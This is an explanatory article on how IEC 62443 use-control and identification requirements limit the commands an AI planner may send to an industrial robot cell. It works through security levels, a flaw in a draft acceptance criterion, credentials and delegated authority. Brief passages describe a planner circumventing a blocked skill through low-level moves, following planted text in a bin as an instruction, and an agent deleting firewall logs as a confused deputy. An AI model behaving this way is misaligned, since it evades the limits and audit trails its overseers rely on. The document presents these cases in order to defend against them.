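# Limiting what an AI planner may command a robot to do under the use control requirements of IEC 62443

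## The standard, the planner and an example robot cell

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on the security of industrial automation and control systems. These systems consist of the controllers, networks and software that run machinery, together with the people and procedures around them. The series was first written for process plants. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an introductory guide from an industry alliance, lists building automation, medical devices and transport among its later uses.

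A robot cell is a control system of this kind. In most cells, the software that gives the orders runs a fixed sequence that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand. An AI planner is the AI model, with the software around it, that chooses a robot's next actions and sends them as commands or programs. It puts the sequence together while the cell is running, so nobody has reviewed that sequence in advance. An engineer can still decide beforehand which commands the planner may send, and the part of IEC 62443 called use control covers these limits.

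### The structure of IEC 62443

Two organizations produce the series: the International Society of Automation (ISA), through its ISA99 committee, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a group within its technical committee 65. According to ISA, ISA99 does most of the drafting, and IEC reviews and adopts the text at the same time. The two versions are identical apart from the preface and foreword, so "IEC 62443-3-3" and "ISA/IEC 62443-3-3" in a contract mean the same document. The plan has fourteen parts, eight of which had been published by June 2025, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA).

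Two of the eight contain the technical requirements. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), covers a whole control system. Part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), covers the individual products in that system, such as embedded devices, network devices and software applications. The integrator who builds a robot cell mainly uses part 3-3, and the company that makes the robot controller uses part 4-2.

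Part 4-2 is also under revision in Europe. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft amendment from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, aligns the text with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The results of the formal enquiry on the draft came in June 2026, and CENELEC gives August 2027 as the publication date. The draft's wording is provisional, but it is worth reading because it adds acceptance criteria to each requirement.

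Both parts sort their requirements under the same seven foundational requirements (FRs). Shortened from CENELEC's descriptions, they are:

- FR 1, identification and authentication control: establish reliably who or what is trying to get access.
- FR 2, use control: hold each authenticated user to its assigned privileges, and monitor how it uses them.
- FR 3, system integrity: protect against unauthorized manipulation or modification.
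- FR 4, data confidentiality: prevent unauthorized disclosure of data, in storage or on the network.
- FR 5, restricted data flow: divide the network into segments and limit unnecessary traffic between them.
- FR 6, timely response to events: report security violations, supply the evidence and correct the problem in time.
- FR 7, resource availability: keep essential functions from degrading or failing under attack.

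FR 1 and FR 2 together make up what many engineers call access control. ISAGCA says they were split because one combined group would have held too many requirements. The split is also useful when the user is a planner, because a planner can prove its identity under FR 1 and then send a command that no one meant it to have, which only FR 2 addresses.

Each FR contains numbered requirements, which part 3-3 calls system requirements (SRs) and part 4-2 calls component requirements (CRs). IEC derived the CRs from the SRs and mostly kept the numbers. SR 2.1 and CR 2.1, for example, are both titled "authorization enforcement", but the SR applies to the cell as a whole and the CR to a component such as the robot controller. However, SR 2.3, on portable and mobile devices, has no corresponding CR, and CR 2.13, on physical diagnostic and test interfaces, has no SR of the same number.

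Many SRs and CRs also carry requirement enhancements (REs), which apply only from a certain security level upward. In CENELEC's draft, the baseline requirement of CR 2.1 is enough for security level 1. Level 2 adds two enhancements, level 3 adds another, and level 4 adds a fourth. If a supplier claims to "meet CR 2.1" without naming a level, the buyer can't tell which enhancements the product meets.

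A system can still qualify when one of its products lacks some capability, because the IEC allows a compensating countermeasure, meaning another measure that does the missing job. The IEC gives legacy equipment as the typical case. This provision matters a good deal for robot controllers because they often stay in service for many years.

### Security levels and the attackers behind them

A security level (SL) is a grade of protection from 1 to 4. ISAGCA describes it as a measure of confidence in the system, while the CENELEC draft redefines it as a set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction. Under both definitions, the levels differ by the misuse that the system should withstand. The standard describes that misuse in rather abstract terms (means, resources, skills and motivation), so vendors have supplied examples. The table shows the draft's wording beside the examples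 in *IEC 62443 Standard*, a product-documentation page from the automation manufacturer Schneider Electric.

| Level | Misuse to withstand (CENELEC) | Example (Schneider Electric) |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental misuse | An individual who makes a mistake |
| SL 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | A lone hacker or cybercriminal |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems, moderate motivation | Hacktivists or terrorists, working as a group |
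| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to control systems, high motivation | A nation state with multidisciplinary teams |

According to PLCnext, an industrial automation platform, the SL 2 attacker is any internet user with generic skills, often running automated tools against many plants at once and knowing nothing specific about this one. At SL 3, the attackers are experts who have skills specific to the plant and develop targeted methods for profit.

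A planner does not fit neatly into the table because it has no motivation in the relevant sense. If it misreads a camera image and sends the wrong command, the closest match is the coincidental misuse of SL 1. If an outsider plants text that the planner follows as an instruction, the outsider is the attacker and the level depends on that person's capability, so the same wrong command could belong to SL 3.

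A zone has seven security levels, one for each FR, which IEC writes in FR order as a vector such as (3,3,3,1,2,1,3). The second number is the level for use control. Someone who calls a cell "SL 2" may mean that all seven levels are 2, or may be using the term imprecisely.

The standard distinguishes three types of security level. The target level (SL-T) is the level the owner decides a zone needs after a risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product or system can provide when properly configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installed system actually provides. Part 4-2 covers only capability levels. If a robot controller has an SL-C of 2 for use control but an installer puts every person and program on the administrator account, the achieved level drops sharply even though the controller's capability is unchanged.

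### Users, zones and two kinds of function

In IEC 62443, a "user" can be a person, a software process or a device. CENELEC's draft repeats the phrase "humans, software processes and devices" almost every time the word "user" appears, and the IEC text of 2013 already had a requirement, SR 1.2, on identifying software processes and devices. A planner that opens a connection to a robot controller is a software process that accesses a control system, so it is a user, whether it is a twenty-line script or a large language model. Use control therefore applies to the planner as it does to a maintenance technician, except that the requirement to enforce authorization for software, as opposed to people, begins only at SL 2.

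The person who types "empty the bin" into the planner's chat window is also a user, but of the planner rather than the robot controller, which interacts only with the planner.

A zone is a set of assets grouped for security because they share a level of risk, a function, a location or an owner. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. Under Part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, the designer divides a system into zones and conduits before setting any target level. ISAGCA's list of assets to treat separately includes safety-related equipment and devices that connect through external networks. A planner whose model runs in a remote data centre connects to the cell through an external network, and there is no good reason to put any planner in the same zone as the equipment that stops the robot.

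An essential function is one that the plant needs to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep its equipment available. IEC warns that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures. Requiring a login to use an emergency stop, for example, would create that risk.

"Safety function" is a narrower term from machine safety. It means a function of the robot's safety-rated control system, such as a monitored speed limit or a protective stop when somebody walks up to the arm. A protective stop is also an essential function under IEC 62443, but keeping the robot available for production is essential without being a safety function.

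### How a planner reaches a robot

Planners command robots by three routes, and the routes differ in how much freedom they leave the planner.

With skill calls, the planner picks from a list of tested routines and fills in a few parameters. A skill named "pick part" might take only the number of a bin compartment, because an engineer has already fixed the path, speed and grip force. If the bin has twelve compartments, there are twelve possible calls, and a tester can run all of them in an afternoon.

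With direct controller commands, the planner sends the robot controller the same low-level instructions a programmer would use, such as moving to a position at a given speed, switching on an output or writing a value to a parameter. This allows far more possible commands. A single move within a one-metre cube, at a resolution of one millimetre, has a billion possible target positions, without counting gripper orientation or speed. Testers cannot run them all, so any protection has to come from rules about ranges and combinations.

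With generated programs, the planner writes code in the robot manufacturer's own language or a general one such as Python, and the controller or a nearby computer runs it. The code can contain loops, conditions and positions calculated as it runs, so reading it line by line may not reveal where the arm will end up. CENELEC defines mobile code as code from a source external to the component that can run "without explicit installation by the recipient", and gives scripting languages among its examples. A generated program that starts as soon as it arrives fits that definition and falls under the mobile code requirement, CR 2.4. A program that a technician deliberately installs does not fit it, but the transfer is still subject to use control, since CENELEC names downloading programs among the actions that a user needs privileges to perform.

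Few installations use only one route. A planner that normally calls skills may run on a computer from which the robot also accepts direct commands, because nobody closed that route after commissioning.

AI already controls robots outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which the company opened to outside developers in September 2025, breaks a task into steps and calls functions that the developer has defined, so it uses skill calls. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's neural networks turn camera images into movements without calling predefined skills, so that system is closer to direct commands.

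### The example cell

The example cell and all its numbers are invented. It is simple enough to remember in full and has most of the features that cause trouble in real cells.

A six-axis robot arm moves metal parts of up to 3 kg from a bin to a fixture, which clamps each part for the next operation. A camera points down into the bin. An operator types a request, such as "twenty of the short brackets, then stop", and a language-model planner works out the steps. The planner runs on an industrial PC beside the cell, so no data has to leave the factory network.

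The same PC runs the cell's software, which passes instructions to the robot controller. This software offers 24 commands. Some are skills, such as picking a part or placing it in the fixture. Others are lower-level commands that move the arm to an arbitrary position or write a controller parameter. One loads a new program. The integrator who commissioned the cell needed all 24 commands and left them switched on.

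A separate safety controller reads a laser scanner that monitors the floor around the arm. When somebody steps into the scanned area, the safety controller stops the robot through its own wiring, whatever the planner has commanded. The safety controller is in its own zone, and none of the 24 commands goes to it. Because the scanner monitors only the floor, it offers no protection if the arm drives a 3 kg part into the fixture at full speed or releases it halfway through a move.

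The owner's risk assessment sets a use control target of SL 2 for the zone containing the industrial PC and the robot controller, because ordinary hackers can reach the factory network and SL 2 is the lowest level that requires enforcing software users' privileges. At handover, the cell does not meet even SL 1. Its software accepts any command from any person or program on the PC and does not record which of them sent it.

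## What the use control requirements ask for when the user is software

At handover, any program on the example cell's PC can send any of the 24 commands. The security level (SL) determines how much of this the integrator has to change, because IEC 62443 restricts what people can do starting at SL 1 but restricts software only from SL 2. This difference comes from the authorization enforcement requirement, which is SR 2.1 for the whole cell and CR 2.1 for a single product. Each has a baseline and four enhancements, and the enhancements start at the same security levels in both.

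### Authorization enforcement, clause by clause

The baseline of SR 2.1 applies to people. According to The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1*, an entry in an online compliance reference, the control system must be able to enforce the authorizations of "all human users" to support segregation of duties and least privilege. Segregation of duties divides a sensitive task between users. For example, one technician writes a robot program and another releases it for production. Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions its task requires.

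It is less clear whether the baseline of CR 2.1 covers software. The 2019 text covers all users whom the component has identified and authenticated, not only people, and CENELEC's 2026 draft keeps that wording. But the draft applies the requirement only where the component identifies and authenticates human users, and its acceptance criterion mentions only them. The 2019 text leads to much the same result at SL 1, because a component does not have to identify software at that level and the requirement does not cover users it has not identified.

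RE 1 applies from SL 2 and extends enforcement to every user, including software processes and devices. For a planner, it is the most important clause in FR 2. When the planner sends a command, the system has to check whether that planner may perform that action, and refuse if it may not. The CENELEC draft lists several kinds of acceptable policy, based on the user's identity, its role or rules. The simplest is an access control list, which might let the planner call "pick part" and "place part" but not "write parameter". The draft also allows privileges to vary with the time of day, the location and the means of access, so the same planner could have more permissions through the cell's software than over a direct connection to the robot controller.

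The threat also changes at SL 2. In the draft, use control addresses casual or coincidental misuse at SL 1 and circumvention of the limits from SL 2 upward. A planner can circumvent a limit without hostile intent. If the cell rejects a skill call, a planner tasked with emptying a bin may try to do it through a series of low-level moves instead. An integrator who blocks only the skill has therefore addressed misuse but not circumvention.

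RE 2 also starts at SL 2, but it covers human users only. An authorized role, typically an administrator, must be able to define and change which permissions belong to which role. CENELEC adds that higher roles need not include all the permissions of lower ones, and that a system administrator typically does not have an operator's privileges. Such flexible roles would also be useful for a planner, which may need one command from the technician's set and hardly any from the operator's. However, RE 2 does not require suppliers to offer them for software users. A controller could let the owner create custom roles for people but give software only a built-in "remote client" account with fixed permissions.

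Whether such an account is good enough at SL 2 depends on how the assessor reads "least privilege" in RE 1. If the built-in account permits all 24 commands and the planner needs only a few, the controller enforces an authorization that is broader than necessary. A strict assessor would fail it, but a lenient one might accept that the supplier has made the account responsible for remote control and that its permissions match that responsibility.

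RE 3 starts at SL 3 and adds a supervisor override for a set time or sequence of events. The planner is not the supervisor in either Part 3-3 or CENELEC's draft for components. Part 3-3 ties the override to the authorizations of human users. The CENELEC draft describes a slightly different override, a controlled and audited manual override of automated mechanisms, which lets a supervisor give an operator more freedom in an emergency without a new login.

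RE 4 starts at SL 4 and adds dual approval for actions with serious consequences. Part 3-3 and the 2019 text of part 4-2 refer to serious impact on the industrial process, while the draft refers to serious impact on essential functions. Spoiling a batch of brackets would count under the published wording, but under the draft it would count only if it also endangered somebody or put equipment out of service. CENELEC gives changing the set point of a critical process as an example of an action that needs dual approval, and advises against it where safety depends on an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. The draft does not require both approvers to be people.

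These clauses all concern an enforcement mechanism. CENELEC makes asset owners and system integrators responsible for deciding what it enforces, by assigning privileges to each user, group or role. The standard does not list commands suitable for software or for robots, so a robot controller can meet RE 1 in full even if an integrator has given the connected planner every privilege.

The draft also cautions that enforcement should not harm the system's operational performance. Checking a skill call is unlikely to cause trouble, because one call starts several seconds of motion. But some planners stream target positions to the arm every few milliseconds, and a slow permission check could disturb that motion.

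### What SL 1 requires for a planner

SR 1.2, the identification of software processes and devices, begins at SL 2, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, a table in a handbook on industrial security. A system built to SL 1 therefore does not have to recognize that a connection comes from a planner or limit the commands that arrive through it. If the integrator of the example cell gave every person a login and a suitable role, the cell would meet SR 2.1 at SL 1, and the planner could still send all 24 commands.

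The products inside such a cell may not check permissions themselves. For CR 2.1, SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, an industrial drive manufacturer's SL 1 conformity statement, recommends compensating measures at system level. It marks all four enhancements only with an "o", which probably means that they require no measure at SL 1. This is a legitimate way to meet the standard, but a planner with a network path to such a product may face no permission check unless the integrator has put one in front of the product.

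Leaving software unrestricted also weakens the limits on people. Suppose an operator in the example cell may start and stop production but may not write controller parameters. At SL 1, the cell has to enforce this only when the operator uses the control panel. The operator can still change a parameter by typing a request into the planner's chat window, because the planner can write the parameter over an unrestricted connection.

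A few requirements that start at SL 1 do apply to a planner. In CENELEC's draft, the mobile code requirement includes control over which users, including software processes, may transfer code to a component. Audit records must include the source of each event, which may be a software process. Both requirements are difficult to meet properly at SL 1. A component cannot let one program transfer code and refuse another if it cannot reliably tell them apart, so the practical choice at SL 1 is often to let no software transfer code, or to accept code from only one network address.

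This order suits AI planners poorly. Their everyday mistakes resemble the coincidental misuse that SL 1 addresses, but no general limit on their commands applies until SL 2. The order made more sense when control software ran only fixed sequences and people made most of the unexpected requests. An owner who adds a planner to an SL 1 cell should raise the use control target to SL 2, or at least adopt RE 1 and SR 1.2 voluntarily.

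### FR 2 by level and type of user

The table gives the starting levels in the 2019 edition of part 4-2, with the part 3-3 level in brackets where it differs. The European draft keeps the same starting levels for 2.1 to 2.11. "Humans only" marks the clauses that do not protect against a software user or record its actions.

| Requirement | Starts at | Covers software users? | What it means for a planner |
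|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Authorization enforcement | SL 1 | Humans only | No limit on its commands |
| 2.1 RE 1 Enforcement for all users | SL 2 | Yes | Each command needs a permission that the planner holds |
| 2.1 RE 2 Permission mapping to roles | SL 2 | Humans only | The supplier may fix the permissions of software accounts |
| 2.1 RE 3 Supervisor override | SL 3 | Humans only in part 3-3; broader in the draft | A supervisor can lift limits for a time, but the planner cannot |
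| 2.1 RE 4 Dual approval | SL 4 | No user type given | A command with serious consequences needs two approvals |
| 2.2 Wireless use control | SL 1 | Yes | Applies if the planner reaches the robot by radio |
| 2.3 Portable and mobile devices | SL 1 (part 3-3 only) | Covers devices | Applies if the planner runs on a laptop or tablet |
| 2.4 Mobile code | SL 1 | Yes | Restricts who may send generated programs and whether they run |
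| 2.5 Session lock | SL 1 | Humans only | Locks the operator's screen, not the planner's connection |
| 2.6 Remote session termination | SL 2 | Yes | A timeout or an authorized user can end its remote session |
| 2.7 Concurrent session control | SL 3 | Yes | Caps the connections it can hold open |
| 2.8 Auditable events | SL 1 | Yes | A record can give the planner as the source of an event |
| 2.9 Audit storage capacity | SL 1 | No distinction | Frequent commands can fill the log sooner |
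| 2.10 Response to audit failures | SL 1 | No distinction | A full or broken log must not stop an essential function |
| 2.11 Timestamps | SL 1 (SL 2) | No distinction | Lets an investigator match its log with the controller's |
| 2.12 Non-repudiation | SL 1 (SL 3) | Humans only | Shows what a person did, not what the planner did |
| 2.12 RE 1 Non-repudiation for all users | SL 4 | Yes | Establishes whether the planner took a given action |

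An assessor can easily miss the situation described in the session lock row. When the operator walks away, the screen locks after a set time, which meets the requirement. But the planner's connection stays open, so the planner can keep moving parts with nobody logged in. The owner may want this, but the session lock does not prevent it.

The mobile code requirement has a different number in the draft than in older conformity statements. The 2019 edition has a separate clause for each type of product, so SEW-Eurodrive lists the requirement as EDR 2.4, the clause for embedded devices. The draft replaces those clauses with a single CR 2.4 for every type.

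CENELEC also adds an enhancement to CR 2.8 that is not in the 2019 edition. From SL 1, a component must let an authorized user turn off security logging. The clause does not restrict this to human users. An integrator working under the draft should make sure the planner's account doesn't have that permission, since a planner that can disable its own log can leave an investigator without a record to examine.

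### The least privilege constraint in the 2019 edition

The 2019 edition of part 4-2 includes least privilege in several places. CR 2.1 RE 1, for example, requires authorization according to responsibilities and least privilege. The most general provision is the third of four "common component security constraints" (CCSC 3), which IEC's table of contents lists in clause 4, before the numbered requirements. The other three constraints cover support for essential functions, compensating countermeasures and the software development process.

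CCSC 3 is a common constraint, which means it governs how a supplier meets all the other requirements. It requires a component to offer permissions that are narrow enough, and that map to roles flexibly enough, for the finished system to apply least privilege. A robot controller that offered only "read everything" and "do everything" would have trouble meeting this constraint, even if it enforced both permissions reliably.

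The constraint also has no security level. The 2019 edition's annex on levels maps only CRs and REs, so CCSC 3 applies equally to products built to SL 1 and SL 4. For planners, the benefit is modest. CCSC 3 does not oblige an SL 1 controller to enforce limits on software, but it makes the controller more likely to have separate permissions for moving the arm, writing parameters and loading programs. An integrator can use those permissions when building a stricter system around the controller.

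In part 3-3, SR 2.1 itself requires least privilege from the baseline upward, and RE 1 extends this requirement to software users at SL 2. An integrator assessing the whole cell therefore has this obligation whatever happens to CCSC 3 in part 4-2.

### How the 2026 draft changes it

CENELEC's draft amendment of February 2026 deletes CCSC 3, the constraint that required least privilege, and makes clause 4.4, where it appeared, a clause on the software development lifecycle. Only the enhancement CR 2.1 RE 1 would then require least privilege, as it already did in the 2019 edition alongside the constraint.

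As a result, least privilege is no longer required of a supplier at SL 1, because RE 1 does not apply there. The guidance under the baseline still states that enforcement makes least privilege possible, but guidance is not binding. From SL 2 upward, least privilege is still required, but only within a single clause about authorization, and it no longer constrains the rest of the supplier's design.

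The deletion is defensible, because a constraint without a level or an acceptance criterion is difficult to evaluate. For example, it is hard to judge whether permissions are granular enough without knowing the system. The draft is meant to give evaluators something to measure, so it adds applicability rules, lists of evidence and acceptance criteria to each requirement. But the deletion leaves RE 1 as the only clause, so its wording now matters much more.

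### The acceptance criterion that leaves out software

The draft is inconsistent about which users RE 1 covers. The title and the requirement sentence both refer to all users, and the title lists humans, software processes and devices in brackets. The guidance mentions software processes and other devices, and the applicability rule covers every authentication capability of the component. The recommended evidence is a description of the authorization mechanisms for all three kinds of user. But the acceptance criterion for SL 2 begins "For each identified and authenticated human user", and the criteria for SL 3 and SL 4 refer back to it.

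This is probably a mistake. The criterion repeats the one for baseline CR 2.1 word for word and adds "and least privilege" at the end, which suggests that an editor copied the earlier line and forgot to remove "human". The surrounding text has other signs of hasty editing. The rationale for FR 2 still refers the reader to clause 4.4 for assigning privileges to users and roles, although 4.4 would now be about software development. One sentence in the guidance to RE 1 is incomplete and has no verb.

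CR 1.2, the draft's requirement on identifying software, also implies that components are expected to enforce permissions on the software and devices that connect to them. CENELEC explains that a component first identifies the connecting software process or device, and that enforcement of that entity's permissions follows.

A supplier could argue that the drafters deliberately left software users out of the criterion for RE 1, but the argument is weak. The drafters did include software users explicitly in other criteria. The criterion for failed logins (CR 1.11) requires a limit for each type of user, and the one for mobile code covers transfers by humans, software processes and devices. But a deliberate restriction to humans in RE 1 would contradict the title, the requirement and the applicability rule of the same clause, and would make the enhancement only slightly stricter than the baseline.

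If the omission remains in the final text, it creates a gap. The draft defines acceptance criteria as the criteria for evaluating whether a product fulfils a requirement, but classes the lists of evidence as informative. An evaluator could follow the criterion, test a controller with three human accounts, find that each has only the permissions it needs, and record RE 1 as fulfilled. That controller could accept every command from every program and still have a capability level of 2 for use control if it met the other FR 2 requirements.

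This is more serious than an ordinary misprint because it could have legal consequences. According to the catalogue entry for CENELEC's draft, once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the essential requirements of the relevant law, here the Cyber Resilience Act. A controller with no limits on software users might benefit from that presumption unless the word "human" is deleted from one line of the criterion.

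### What an assessor can conclude

An assessor today should use the 2019 text, in which RE 1 covers all users and no acceptance criterion contradicts that. The draft carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and that nobody may refer to it as one, so a supplier cannot use the draft's criterion to justify leaving software out of RE 1.

Even if the draft became final without a correction, the sounder reading would be that the requirement sentence sets the obligation and the criterion tests only part of it. The draft leaves some room for this reading because it lets an evaluator reach a verdict either by a "check", which is a simple comparison, or by an "examination", which relies on the evaluator's expertise. An evaluator who only compares the product with the criterion would pass a controller that limits people but not software. One who examines the controller could ask for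 the evidence the draft recommends, including the description of how authorization works for software processes, and refuse a pass if there is none. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same controller.

An evaluator who passes a product after testing only human accounts should at least say so in the report, for example by writing "RE 1 met, tested with human users only". An integrator can then see that the planner's limits need checking, which "met" alone would not show.

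The published text leaves similar ambiguity. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 Foundational Requirement-2 Assessment details* (Kumar, Nieddu and Balakumar, 2025) describes an assessment of CIP, an industrial Linux platform, by the certification company Bureau Veritas. The result for RE 1 is "Met", based on the same test as the baseline. That test confirms that users without supervisor privileges cannot obtain them and that the privileges they do have work correctly. The explanations under RE 1 and RE 2 also seem to be swapped, since the text under RE 1 is about roles and the text under RE 2 is about software processes and devices.

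Using one test for both requirements is fairly reasonable on Linux, because every program runs under a user account, and a mechanism that stops an account from gaining supervisor privileges also stops the programs running under it. The test cannot cover the content of robot commands. If the example cell's PC ran on this platform, Linux could prevent the planner from reading another account's files, but it would not distinguish "pick part" from "write parameter" when both travel over the same connection to the cell's software. Kumar and colleagues recommend that applications with their own authorization logic implement a dedicated mechanism for it. Most of the work on RE 1 for a robot cell goes into that mechanism.

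An assessor can settle the matter by asking the supplier which part of the product refuses a command from an authenticated program that lacks permission for it. The supplier can demonstrate such a part with a single refused command. If the product has none, the integrator needs a compensating countermeasure, such as a command gateway, which is software between the planner and the robot controller that checks each command and forwards or refuses it.

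### Where the texts stand

The amendment to part 4-2 is still a draft. The technical committee now has the results of CENELEC's enquiry, so there is time to correct the criterion before the planned publication in August 2027.

The draft proposes that national standards bodies adopt the amendment within 12 months of its becoming available and withdraw conflicting standards within 36 months, although the second figure is still to be confirmed. If the amendment is published on schedule, the 2019 edition could remain in circulation alongside the amended version until about August 2030. A purchase contract for a robot controller should therefore give the standard's edition as well as its part number, and state that RE 1 covers software users.

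Part 3-3 still applies in its published form. CENELEC's draft refers to the European edition of 2019, which reproduces the IEC text of 2013. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026), a scheme for control systems already in operation, took effect on 17 February 2026 and certifies against part 3-3 among other parts. The system-level obligation for the example cell, which has a use control target of SL 2, is therefore clear whatever happens to the component draft. SR 2.1 RE 1 requires the cell to limit the planner's commands, and SR 1.2 requires it to identify and authenticate the planner first.

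## Giving the planner its own identity, sessions and log entries

A permission belongs to a user, so the example cell cannot apply one until it can identify the user who sent a command. Suppose the industrial PC runs both the planner and a commissioning tool, and only the tool needs to write controller parameters. If both programs connect to the cell's software in the same way, the software has to accept "write parameter" from both or from neither. The planner's permissions would then apply to every program on the PC that connects that way.

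The robot controller cannot tell the programs apart either, because its only client is the cell's software. The planner therefore has to identify itself to the cell's software, and the integrator has to close any direct connection from the PC to the controller or add a check there too.

### What SR 1.2 and CR 1.2 require

SR 1.2, which starts at SL 2, requires a control system to identify and authenticate software processes and devices. Identification establishes which program claims to be connecting, and authentication checks that claim. In O'Reilly's table, the enhancement to SR 1.2, unique identification, starts at SL 3. CENELEC's draft gives CR 1.2 the same levels and requires a component both to authenticate the programs that connect to it and to authenticate itself to them. This lets a planner detect an impostor that sends it false robot positions.

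The draft requires unique identification for people from SL 2 but for software only from SL 3, so at SL 2 the planner may share an identity with another program. The draft also accepts location, "physical or logical", as a way to authenticate software, which seems to include a rule such as "accept connections from this PC's network address". That rule keeps other machines out but does not distinguish the planner from the commissioning tool on the same PC. Sharing an identity also weakens CR 2.1 RE 1, the SL 2 requirement to limit software users' commands, because the shared identity must have every permission that any of its programs needs.

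A cell built to SL 2 could therefore pass even if the planner and the commissioning tool shared one identity. The integrator should still give the planner its own, which takes little work in a cell with a handful of programs.

A certified operating system does not solve this. The documentation of CIP, the industrial Linux platform that Bureau Veritas assessed, states that the platform can't meet CR 1.2, so applications have to. It suggests combining a device identity from a certificate or a security chip with the active user account and the process ID, the number Linux gives a running program. The process ID changes at every restart, so it can identify the program later only if a log records which program had it at the time.

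### Choosing a credential

Letting the planner log in with the operator's account is the quickest option, but if the planner then writes a parameter, the log attributes the change to the operator. In a robot cell, this undermines CR 2.12, which applies from SL 1 and requires a component with a human user interface to be able to determine whether a given person took a particular action. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, although people now commonly do it with AI agents.

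A service account is an account for a program. It gives the planner its own permissions and its own name in the log, and for many older controllers it is probably the best option. Its weakness is that the password or fixed key is usually stored in a file on the PC, and anyone who copies it can act as the planner. CENELEC's draft requires a limit on the lifetime of software passwords only at SL 4. The integrator should also block people from logging in to this account. Otherwise, someone guessing passwords at the screen could lock the planner out in the middle of a job, because CR 1.11 requires a lockout after repeated failed attempts.

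With a certificate, the planner keeps a private key and proves that it has the key without sending it. From SL 2, CR 1.9 requires a component that uses this method to check the signature, the data attached to the public key and the proof of possession. CENELEC describes the common mistake of verifying the signature without verifying that the key belongs to a trusted entity. Cell software with this fault would accept a certificate that an attacker had created.

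Each running copy of the planner should have its own certificate, so that the cell can refuse a trial copy while accepting the production one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the same recommendation for AI agents in general. It adds that the owner should keep a registry of agents and deny access to any agent or key not in it. On the example PC, the certificate identifies the planner only if the planner runs under its own Linux or Windows account and no other ordinary account can read the key file. The software around the model should hold the key and keep it out of the model's input, because a model can repeat anything it is given.

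Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. ASD's ACSC favours credentials that expire when the job is complete. CENELEC's more cautious draft accepts short lifetimes as a substitute where a control system cannot check for revoked certificates, but warns that they can cause significant operational problems. For example, if the planner's certificate lasts ten minutes and the plant's certificate server fails for half an hour, the planner loses its connection, perhaps while the gripper is holding a part. A reasonable compromise for the example cell is a certificate that lasts 12 hours and renews every 6. It always has at least 6 hours left when the server fails, and a stolen copy works for 12 hours at most.

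### Whose authority the planner uses

When an operator types a request and the planner sends the commands, the cell can check each command against the planner's permissions, the operator's permissions, or the overlap of the two. In a hypothetical cell, technicians also use the planner to adjust grip settings, so it is allowed to write parameters. Operators are allowed to load an approved program at the control panel, but nobody wants the planner to load programs.

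| Command | Planner's permissions | Operator's permissions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write parameter | Yes | No | No |
| Load program | No | Yes | No |

If the cell checks only the planner's permissions, the operator can still change parameters through the chat window, as in an SL 1 cell. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a person with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to act for them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. A user outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and an ordinary permission check would not catch this because the agent's permissions allow it.

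If the cell checks only the operator's permissions, the planner can load programs, possibly including one it has just written. The planner also gets more permissions when the operator is more senior, so an administrator who asks for twenty brackets gives it administrator permissions for the length of that job.

The overlap avoids both problems because the planner and the requester must both hold the permission. A technician can still ask the planner to adjust the grip, since both hold "write parameter". The overlap gives less protection against planted instructions. If the planner follows text on a label in the bin as an instruction, the cell still treats the resulting command as the logged-in person's request. Administrators should therefore use the planner from an ordinary account.

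The overlap is harder to build because the cell's software has to know who made the request behind each command. It can't rely on the planner to report this, since a planner that misreads a request may also misreport who made it. Instead, the chat window can attach a signed token that identifies the operator, and the planner passes the token on unchanged. NIST names OAuth 2.0, a widely used web standard for delegating access, as a starting point. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that should help narrow permissions as one program delegates to another.

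On a long job, the operator may go home before the robot finishes, perhaps after the eighth bracket. The token could cover twenty brackets or one hour, whichever ends first. The cell should still check every command against the current permissions, because ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can exploit a permission checked only at start-up. If the operator loses a permission during the job, the robot can finish its current skill, and the cell can refuse the next skill that needs that permission.

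Some jobs will also stop because the operator lacks a permission that the planner has, and the operator will have to call a technician. After a few such calls on a night shift, somebody will suggest adding the permission to the operator role. That would restart the line, but it would also let every operator use the permission from the control panel.

The standard does not require the overlap. FR 1 and FR 2 in CENELEC's draft have no clause on one user acting for another, and CR 2.1 RE 1 applies to whichever user sends the command, which is the planner. If only operators use the planner, the integrator can get the same protection without tokens by giving the planner no permission that operators lack. The extra work makes sense when people with different roles share the chat window.

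### Sessions and sub-agents

Checking the requester's permissions makes the session lock (CR 2.5) more important, because anyone who reaches an unlocked chat window can use the absent operator's permissions. CENELEC's draft lets another authorized person with the same or higher permissions unlock the session. The chat window should then attach that person's name to later requests.

CR 2.6, which starts at SL 2, covers remote sessions. The draft defines these as sessions in which a user communicates from outside the component's trusted boundary. A planner in a distant data centre clearly meets that definition, but an assessor could argue either way about one on a PC beside the robot. The component must be able to end the session automatically after inactivity or manually at an authorized user's command; either is enough. An inactivity timeout does little against a misbehaving planner, which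 is usually active, and even an idle planner may poll the robot's status every second and never time out. The integrator should therefore specify manual termination.

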